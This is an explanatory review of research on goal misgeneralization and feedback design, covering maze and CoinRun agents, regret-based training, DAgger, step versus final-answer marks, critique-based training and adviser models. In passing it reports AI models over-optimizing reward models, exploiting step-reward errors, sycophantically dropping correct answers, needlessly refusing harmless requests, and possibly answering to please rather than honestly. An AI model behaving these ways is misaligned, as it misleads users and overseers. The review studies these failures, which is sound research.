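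In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that when the cheese is two squares from the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner will probably come close to the cheese anyway, so the mistake barely reduces its reward.

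### How often the goals must come apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how rare the informative levels can be. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still fall short on the right one by more than a set amount. In three maze games, they varied the share of these levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

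| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't work in every game. These shares are also much larger than a learner following Bayes' rule would need. Training keeps generating new levels, so even at a share of 1% the mouse in the first game regularly saw levels where the cheese had moved, yet it kept heading for the corner.

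Ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal because it maximizes average reward. Suppose a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, the best possible score on every level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner still averages at least 0.999. If training stops within 0.001 of the best possible average, it can end with a mouse that ignores cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that this failure is possible, but their theorem doesn't establish how likely it is.

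Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected score of a policy on level θ, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret on ordinary levels and high regret on levels where the cheese has been moved. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. Once the mouse learns to find the cheese, its regret on those levels disappears and the adversary moves on to others.

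An agent whose worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the lowest possible will also score within ε of the best on any mix of those levels. Real training methods only approximate this. In the first game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The most advanced method, which could edit levels and was given the best achievable score on each, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tested.

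Without that knowledge, the adversary has to estimate the best achievable score from the agent's own record. If the agent has never done well on a level, its record contains no sign that it could do better, so the adversary underestimates the agent's regret. In the game with keys and chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on these estimates.

Researchers can also create informative situations on purpose. *EVOKE* (2026) trains language-model agents by keeping the situation fixed and changing the goal. At an online checkout, for instance, the agent should place the order if the goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection. An agent that has learned only what people usually do at a checkout will get one of these wrong.

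### Situations that no supervisor can provide

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. This is reasonable for cheese, which anyone can see, but in other tasks a person may be unable to judge the cases that would separate two goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse a program that answers questions about the weather. Its developers want it to report what it believes, but they can check its answers only against what they can observe.

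The program could learn to give honest answers or to give answers that its developers would judge to be true. If all of their judgments in training are correct, both goals lead to the same feedback. The goals differ only where the developers would be wrong, and feedback in those cases would reward the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely, and training could still produce an honest program if honesty happens to be easier to learn.

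### When the right goal comes second

So far, the informative levels have been mixed in with the other training levels. A developer who discovers a wrong goal late may instead add a second round of training with the right one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents keep from an earlier round. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained another 96 first on one object and then on a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

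After the second round of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it would have without the earlier training.

Brown and Young's model of these preferences gives a simple explanation. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the features of the current goal until the object reaches a target value. The table works this out for a target of 4, with all features equally easy to learn. (The full model lets some features count for more than others.)

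| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After the first round, a red diamond is already worth 2 because it is red. The second round needs to add only 2 more, split between "red" and "diamond". The agent now reaches red diamonds reliably, but it values a red cross at 5 and a red diamond at 4. The model predicts that in a maze with both, the agent would choose the red cross, its old goal, about 73% of the time.

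This is the same ambiguity as with the coin. If a maze in the second round contains only a red diamond, an agent that seeks red things will already head for it, which leaves little to correct. Adding a red cross to the maze would distinguish that goal from the intended one. A late correction may therefore need contrasting cases even more than an early one.

The order of the two rounds seems to matter less than this example may suggest. A version of the model that left out order predicted the agents' preferences nearly as well as the full model. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for a fairly small part of the variation. They used only one type of network, one learning method and one kind of maze.

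It is hard to predict which features an agent will rely on. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went by colour, choosing the gem in 89% of 102 tests.

### Judgments collected only at the start

In all of these experiments, the game supplied the reward. If people supply it by comparing samples of behaviour, it also matters when in training the samples come from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents with a reward model that learned from people's comparisons of one- or two-second clips, and people kept comparing new clips while the agents trained.

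The researchers then tested a version that used only comparisons from the beginning of training. A program made these comparisons from the game's true score, so human error played no part. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the situations an agent reaches change as it learns. A beginner at Pong misses most balls and presumably wins few points, so early clips would show clearly that missing the ball is bad but contain little evidence about scoring. "Don't lose points" and "win the game" fit such clips about equally well. The two goals reward different behavior only in the long rallies of a competent player, which nobody had judged.

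The full method collected a batch of comparisons at the start of training, then halved the rate of new requests each time the agent's total playing time doubled. Each doubling therefore brought roughly the same number of new comparisons. Christiano and colleagues wanted a reward model that was good from the start but could also adapt as the agent reached new situations. When real people made the comparisons, they worked at uneven rates, and the researchers suspect that too many of their judgments came from a narrow range of situations.

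The researchers also tried to pick informative clips automatically, by training three reward models and asking for feedback on the pairs of clips where the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random, so disagreement between models is at best a rough guide to where feedback will help.

### How a learner leaves the judged behaviour behind

An agent can also change its surroundings so much that its earlier feedback no longer applies. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping more was always better, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilful, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back.

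This agent got immediate, correct feedback on everything it did, but it could not learn the difference between the two goals until it was good enough to do damage. When Shah and colleagues changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent learned the difference too late to use it. In such cases, a supervisor would have to create a situation that shows the difference early, for example by starting some games with only a few trees.

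In another of their games, agents collected apples and picked up shields to protect themselves from monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around, and in longer games it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Training on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, solved the problem.

Small errors can have a similar effect when a program copies an expert, because they take it into situations that the expert's examples never covered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how such errors add up. Suppose a task has T steps, a mistake costs at most 1 per step, and the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step on the expert's path. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake. A slip at the first step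 can then cost T, a slip at the second T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

so doubling the length of the task can roughly quadruple the cost.

### Corrections where the learner actually goes

Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains to copy her actions.
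2. The program performs the task itself and records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these answers to all of its earlier data, retrains, and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert acts from then on. This limit grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.001 and u = 5, doubling a task from 100 to 200 steps raises the limit from 0.5 to 1, while the limit for plain copying rises from 10 to 40.

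This guarantee needs several assumptions. The expert must be able to say what she would do in situations she would never have reached herself, and someone must let the program make the mistakes that lead there. She must also be able to recover quickly from a wrong action. If one slip can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. The program must be able to match the expert closely in all the collected situations, or ε will stay high. Finally, its learning method must do nearly as well over the rounds as the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove this for a mathematically convenient class of problems that does not generally include training a neural network.

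DAgger worked well in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a human expert supplied the steering. A program that only copied her laps kept falling off the track, and more laps did not help because they were too similar. With DAgger, the program almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a program that copied an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its examples never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's program got stuck there in early rounds, received the right actions for those situations, and learned to free itself.

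The expert can answer after the program has finished, as long as the answers are about the situations the program reached. DAgger is therefore a strong argument for collecting corrections throughout training, but not for giving each one immediately.

DAgger also would not have solved CoinRun by itself. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent could make every possible mistake on the way there and be shown the correct action each time, and its data would still fit "go right". DAgger finds situations that the learner reaches through its own behaviour, but the coin's position depends on how somebody designed the level.

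### Asking a mentor for help

If developers can't foresee every informative situation, perhaps the agent can recognise one and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and a second agent, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved, and could ask the mentor which action to take.

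The simplest rule was for the agent to ask for help whenever it seemed unsure what to do, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability. This always improved its results. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle. It mostly asked after it had reached the far right wall and found no coin, when it had usually already made the mistake.

These signals measured uncertainty about the next action, and an agent that has learned to go right would not be uncertain about its next action when it passes a coin. A learner that still treated both going right and getting the coin as possible goals would detect a conflict at that point, because the two goals require different actions. Ordinary training had produced a single policy that did not track the other possible goal.

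Trinh and colleagues next tried a program that detects unusual images, applying it to the raw screen and to the agent's internal representation of it. Both versions did better than the rules based on uncertainty, but neither beat asking for help at random moments. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent reaches the coin, when the mentor can still guide it there.

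To find out how well asking could work, the researchers trained two more programs to decide when to ask, directly on the levels with moved coins. The one that saw the raw screen asked in 11.4% of moments when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of moments when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent did not represent the coin at all, because it never needed to tell the coin from the end of the level during training. This is consistent with what Langosco and colleagues found when they examined a critic. But their agent reached the coin more often than an agent that could not see the coin would have, so some agents may represent it weakly.

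A larger follow-up suggests that the problem extends beyond CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency was among the stronger methods. Among programs that could train under the test conditions, those with access to the raw observations beat those using only the agent's internal signals in 15 of the 19 environments. The experts were also programs, and every request carried the same penalty, whereas a real supervisor might answer badly or tire of being asked.

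In newer work, robots ask people about the objective instead of the next action. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot work out which features of a task a person's earlier teaching left unclear, then ask her to compare behaviours that differ in those features and tell her what to look for. In simulation, this way of choosing questions performed up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies unclear features from how much they vary between demonstrations, then asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

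An agent using a method like these could ask about the coin before running past one. But it can only ask about features it represents, and the agent that Trinh and colleagues studied apparently had no feature for the coin.

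## Marks on steps and written explanations for language models

A mark on the answer to a maths problem can be ambiguous in the same way as the score in CoinRun. A language model can be marked correct whether it reasons well or reaches the right number by faulty steps. Because language models usually write out their working, people can reduce this ambiguity by marking each step. They can also explain a mistake in words, which would have been useless to the CoinRun agent.

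Researchers call marks on steps "process supervision" and marks on final answers "outcome supervision". Both are verification feedback. They differ more in how detailed the feedback is than in when it arrives, since people usually mark the steps after the model has finished the whole solution.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of introducing a mistake. About 35% of solutions will contain no mistakes. If someone marks a solution wrong without saying where, the first mistake could be in any of the ten steps, though the probability falls from 15% for the first step to 6% for the last. On harder problems, where each step has a 30% chance of going wrong, only 3% of solutions contain no mistakes. A mark of "wrong" is then almost certain in advance, so it carries little information, but the position of the first mistake still varies between solutions.

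### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To train a model on final answers alone, they had it write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those with the right answer, and repeated the process. To supervise each step, they trained a model to copy solutions written by people.

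At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers took the most common answer. They also tried choosing the best solution with a reward model. One reward model had learned only which solutions ended in the right answer. Another had also learned from people who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before that mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect.

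| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model, final-answer marks | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model, final-answer marks | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model, step marks | 14.1% | 3.5% |

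The model trained on final answers was nearly as accurate as the one trained on human solutions, but more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. To find the number for two days, it wrote that there are "2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer.

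The first two rows differ in more than granularity, because human solutions supply the right steps, while a check of the final answer shows only whether the result was right. The last two rows are a closer test of step marks, and they differ very little. The step error rates are also uncertain. Counting only mistakes that both human raters marked lowers the 19.8% and 11.4% in the first two rows to 7.9% and 4.8%.

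The reward model trained on final answers may have done well because it had learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions agreed with people's step marks 85% of the time, but with final-answer marks only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

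Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer benefit from step marks in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used harder competition problems and models based on GPT-4. People gave about 800,000 labels to steps in 75,000 solutions.

At first, the labellers judged several possible next steps while a solution was still in progress, and the solution continued from one of the good ones. This often produced long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, or bad steps that needed constant supervision. The researchers therefore switched to complete solutions, which supplied about 95% of the labels. This moved feedback from during the task to after it, but the researchers switched to save labellers' time and did not test which timing taught the model more.

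When labelling complete solutions, people stopped at the first wrong step, which kept the comparison with final-answer marks simple. Both kinds of mark show that every step of a correct solution is fine and that a wrong solution contains a mistake. The step marks add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also kept the labelling effort similar for both kinds, because a person without an easy way to check the answer has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong.

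The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. This slightly favours short solutions. If every step gets 0.95, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36. When the model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

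The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They used their large reward model instead of human labellers to mark solutions, and trained smaller reward models on identical sets. Step marks worked better than final-answer marks at every amount of data. They also worked better than the large model's marks on whole solutions, even though those marks could reject a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, so knowing where the mistake was helped in itself.

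Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found less benefit from step marks because they had less data, with fewer than 10,000 step marks. In Lightman and colleagues' own results, a few step marks led to about the same performance as many final-answer marks, and step marks did better only as their number grew. But Lightman and colleagues tested only how well a reward model picks from finished solutions and never used it to train the model that writes them. Training is a harder test, because the model being trained can learn to exploit mistakes that the reward model misses.

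### When final answers are enough in principle

Final-answer marks may contain more information about individual steps than they seem to. If two attempts differ only in their last step, the difference between their total scores is the difference in value between those steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses this idea to prove when total scores are enough.

They consider a task with H steps, each of which earns a reward, and a learner that sees only the total R for each attempt τ. The learner picks the reward function whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals:

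r̂ = the function r that minimises Σ [r(τ) − R]²

Here r(τ) is the sum of the estimated rewards along the attempt. Suppose the data contain n attempts and the learner chooses among M possible reward functions, one of which is correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error in estimating the value of a new policy is at most about

H^(3/2) · √[C · log(M/δ) / n]

The coverage number C compares the new policy with the policy that produced the data. For each action in each situation, the ratio is how often the new policy takes that action divided by how often the old one did. C is the largest of these ratios.

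Suppose the old policy chose left or right at random at each of ten steps, and the new one always goes left. If a situation is defined only by the step number, the new policy goes left twice as often as the old one in each situation, so C is 2. Researchers had thought that learning from totals required coverage of whole attempts. The new policy produces ten lefts in a row 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often as the old one, so covering whole attempts would be far harder.

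Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from total rewards is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Those factors could still be large. With a cubic factor, for example, doubling the length of a task could require eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

A bigger difficulty is that the result gives a much weaker guarantee for language models that choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For these models, the situation is the whole text so far, so two solutions that diverge never return to the same situation. In the example, C therefore rises to 1,024 as well. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for direct preference optimization. The better guarantee would apply only if a learner could treat different texts as equivalent, perhaps because they had established the same intermediate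 result.

Their second result is about marking steps without human labellers. A program has a model complete an unfinished solution many times and counts how often the answer is right. This success rate can be misleading, but Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of each step, the quantity MacGlashan and colleagues used to interpret praise, can serve as its reward.

For example, suppose a model chooses its first step, A or B, at random. After A, every continuation succeeds 80% of the time. After B, one continuation always succeeds and another always fails, and the model again chooses at random. The table shows the total step reward for the best route through A and the best route through B.

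| Route | Success rates as rewards | Advantages as rewards | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then any continuation | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 | 80% |
| B, then the right continuation | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 | 100% |

A program that adds up success rates would choose A because of its promising start. If it used advantages instead, it would correctly choose B and learn the continuation that always works.

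### Step marks in 2026

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research up to July 2026, reports that training relies increasingly on final outcomes. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two out of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25 before any rescaling. Every token in an answer gets the same number. Training therefore discourages the good steps in a wrong answer along with the mistake, and relies on good steps appearing more often in right answers.

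This becomes less reliable as attempts get longer. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on a maths competition. In one set-up for software tasks, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of later correct actions can receive the same penalty. Zhang also proves that if the outcome depends on something missing from the written record, the record may not show whether an action helped or did harm.

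Developers still use single scores for long tasks. *QUEST* (2026), for example, trains research agents with a reward based on a rubric and fact-checking, and applies the same total score to every part of an attempt.

One problem with marking steps is the cost of labelling them. Another is that a reward model for steps can be wrong, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained against one can exploit its errors without reasoning any better. Such reward models also generalize poorly. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on which they did worse than general language models asked to judge, when the data differed from the kind they had trained on. For agents, it may be unclear whether a single action was right, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers often have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

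Much recent work therefore tries to produce step marks without asking people. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes methods that build labels automatically or use formal verification tools, and uses programmed checks of its own. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) presents a method that learns from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step.

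*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a small number of step labels with many final-answer labels. In its model, a step can break a line of reasoning and a later step can repair it. Labels that stop at the first mistake cannot represent such a repair.

A small experiment suggests that step marks can still help but can also distort reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. A step earned credit if it matched a calculation in the reference solution. The model trained on step marks answered 63.7% of test questions correctly, and the one trained on final answers 53.8%.

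The abstract also describes the reasoning as more valid, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound, against 40% for the other model. Its solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. Putting 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the final answer produced more correct answers (61.1%) and more sound solutions (60%). The sample is small and the paper gives only one result for each kind of training, so these differences could partly be chance, but rewarding separate steps clearly does not guarantee that they will form a sound solution.

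### Turning a critique into a training signal

A step mark can locate a mistake but not explain it. A written critique can do both, but training changes a model's weights by means of numbers, so the words have to be converted somehow. One method has the model use the critique to revise its own answer:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. The model reads the prompt, its answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer.
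4. Training makes the model more likely to give the revised answer to the original prompt.

The last step minimises

loss = −log P(revised answer | prompt)

The critique is deliberately left out of this formula. The model had the critique when it wrote the revision but learns to produce the revision without it, which is how a comment on one answer can affect later ones.

Suppose a model summarises a landlord's letter and leaves out the date by which the tenant must reply. A critic points this out, and the revised summary includes the date but drops the new rent. Step 4 treats both changes as improvements. The same kind of overcorrection occurred when a push lowered the robot's cup but also moved it towards the laptop. Having the model write several revisions and keeping the one with the fewest changes other than the added date would reduce the problem.

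Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, credit Scheurer and colleagues with a 2022 version of this method. Their own experiments instead use critiques to improve the reward model that scores the answers. One version takes a similar approach with the reward model, which grades answers using an expert's comments and then learns to produce the same grades without them. *RRC* (2026) also trains reward models on written feedback, using 40,500 comparisons that people annotated with comments and analysis.

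### Expert comments during training

Ye and Benton wanted to train models on tasks where an expert can judge quality but has no time to read every answer. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment. In both tasks, a stronger language model played the expert, writing a detailed critique and giving a score out of 100.

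A weaker reward model, based on the model in training, learned from these judgments and then scored the answers during training. At first, the expert's scores rose along with the reward model's. Eventually, the model learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly but the expert disliked, and the expert's scores began to fall, a problem called over-optimization. The researchers therefore paused training at intervals to collect expert comments on the latest answers and update the reward model.

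As a benchmark, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method achieved and how many times fewer expert judgments it needed.

| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert comments | 8% | 39% |
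| Grading instructions based on comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on comments, smaller amounts | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Trained on comments, larger amounts | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Grading instructions based on comments helped the reward model with stories, but it did at least as well without them on research plans. Training the reward model on comments worked much better in both tasks. Even the smallest version for stories began with 3,000 expert judgments and added 1,500 at each update, which would be a lot of work for a human expert.

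Ye and Benton also compared comments with scores on the story task. A reward model trained only on scores led to over-optimization within 200 training steps after every update. One trained on the same number of full judgments, including comments, stayed useful for much longer. In a smaller test, a reward model that learned only from the comments did as well as one that learned from both comments and scores with the same amount of data. Each achieved about 80% of the full improvement, so the scores seem to have added little.

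But the score-only reward model produced a number directly, while those trained on comments wrote an assessment first. Writing an assessment might help even a reward model that wasn't trained on an expert's comments. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a reward model only on scores but have it write an assessment first. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert's comments might be less consistent than a language model's.

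Collecting comments over several rounds mattered. When the researchers restarted training on stories from the original model, reward models from the second and third rounds produced the full improvement. The first-round reward model did not, because it had learned only from the untrained model's stories. Christiano and colleagues found much the same in Pong, where early clips showed too little skilled play.

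It was harder to tell which answers most deserved a comment. Ye and Benton tried choosing examples for the grading instructions where the reward model was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert, but neither method worked better than choosing at random. Lightman and colleagues needed about 2.6 times less data when they chose wrong solutions that looked convincing, but they were choosing large training sets, while Ye and Benton's instructions could draw on only about ten examples at a time.

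### Correct labels and worded advice

Written feedback can also improve a trained model's reply before the user sees it. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One replied to users, and the other checked each reply for unsafe content and needless refusals, such as declining to answer "How can I steal someone's heart?" If the second model found a problem, it wrote advice, and the first revised its reply once.

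To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers also tested a system that always had the correct label for the reply (unsafe or a needless refusal). It turned the label into a fixed sentence about what the model should avoid. The table compares this system with the others. The figures for unsafe replies are averages over three sets of adversarial prompts, and those for needless refusals come from two sets of harmless prompts.

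| System | Unsafe replies | Needless refusals, OR-Bench | Needless refusals, FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Correct label in a fixed sentence | 7.0% | 28.2% | 5.0% |
| Written advice, no extra training | 13.4% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Both models trained together | 3.7% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the correct labels with their fully trained system and conclude that detailed feedback is crucial, especially for reducing refusals. That comparison mixes the effect of wording with the effect of training. The second and third rows make a better comparison because neither system had extra training. On OR-Bench, written advice reduced needless refusals much further than correct labels did, although the model giving the advice classified only 64% of these replies correctly. But correct labels prevented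 more unsafe replies and did slightly better on the second set of harmless prompts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the difference. A model told to stop refusing has to write something that looks risky, so it may need an explanation of why the request is harmless. It needs less justification to remove unsafe content, and for that task an accurate label matters more than an explanation.

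### When the correction is mistaken

A model that is easy to persuade can also give up a correct answer when a user mistakenly says it is wrong. Language models sometimes do this. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

Whether giving way to users' objections helps on average depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose users object to 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 700 correctly receives 70 mistaken objections and 180 justified ones. If it always gives way, and corrects every wrong answer it abandons, it ends with 810 right answers. A model that answers 900 correctly receives 90 mistaken objections and 60 justified ones, so if it always gives way, it ends with at most 870 right answers.

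Training on critiques could encourage that habit. If every critique in the training data is right, "fix real mistakes" and "do what the critic says" lead to the same revisions. More examples of the same kind won't distinguish between these objectives, as with the coin at the end of the level. The data would also need mistaken critiques, with a reward for keeping the original answer.

*The Alignment Waltz* measures how needless corrections can affect a model's replies. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests that mostly have nothing to do with safety, the untrained adviser intervened in 42.6% of cases. After adjusting for length, judges preferred the replies to those of a reference model in 37.2% of comparisons before the advice and 32.2% after it. If the whole loss came from the revised replies, their win rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The model receiving the advice evidently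 accepted much that it should have ignored.

### Feedback only when needed

Zhang and colleagues trained the two models to avoid this. A third language model acts as judge and gives the replying model 1 point for a reply that is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. Training covers both first replies and revisions, so the replying model can lose a point by following bad advice.

The adviser's reward depends on how much its advice changes the reply's score:

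improvement = score after advice − score before advice

If a bad reply becomes good, the improvement is 1. If a good reply becomes bad, it is −1. If the adviser stays silent, it is 0. The full reward is

α · improvement · label + λ · label + γ · format

Here "label" is 1 if the adviser correctly classified the original reply and 0 if not, and "format" is 1 if its output is in the required form. The constants α, λ and γ set the weight of each part.

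Training has two stages. In the first, the replying model stays fixed while the adviser learns to classify replies. In the second, both models learn together. The researchers set λ to zero in this stage because most replies are good by then, and they worried that the adviser would learn to call everything satisfactory.

The improvement term does not penalize advice that makes a reply worse, although the paper describes it that way. Advice can spoil a reply only if the reply was already good. In that case, the adviser must have misclassified it, so "label" is 0 and the −1 disappears. An adviser that gives needless advice loses the λ term in the first stage, but in the second it gets the same reward as if it had stayed silent. Most of the adviser's restraint must therefore come from the first stage, unless some other part of the training preserves it.

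The results are consistent with this. On OR-Bench, the adviser intervened in 29.9% of cases after the first stage and 43.1% after the second. Its classifications were right only about 60% of the time after both stages, but needless refusals still fell from 35.1% to 9.9% because the replying model had also learned.

On ordinary requests, the trained adviser intervened in only 6.7% of cases, and its advice lowered the win rate from 35.9% to 35.3%. The main gain came from intervening less often, and the loss is too small to show whether each intervention also did less harm than before.

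The full system reduced needless refusals on OR-Bench from 45.3% to 9.9%, but most of that reduction did not require advice. A single model trained with the same points for its replies, but without an adviser, reached 11.9% and did slightly better than the full system on the second set of harmless prompts. The adviser helped more clearly with safety, where the average rate of unsafe replies was 3.7% with both models and 12.2% with one.

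## Rating advice before or after its consequences are known

A customer who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the answer as soon as she reads it, but she may not find out whether the advice was good until the television arrives. Waiting to rate advice can therefore give the rater new information, whereas when people rate an agent's actions live, their reaction time only makes it harder to tell which action they mean.

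In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a rater's knowledge of the outcome changes what a chatbot learns. They trained some chatbots on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after a conversation, and others on ratings that the customer gave after learning how the purchase had turned out. Because a language model simulated the outcome, the customer could give these hindsight ratings with more information but little delay.

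### A shop assistant that learned to please

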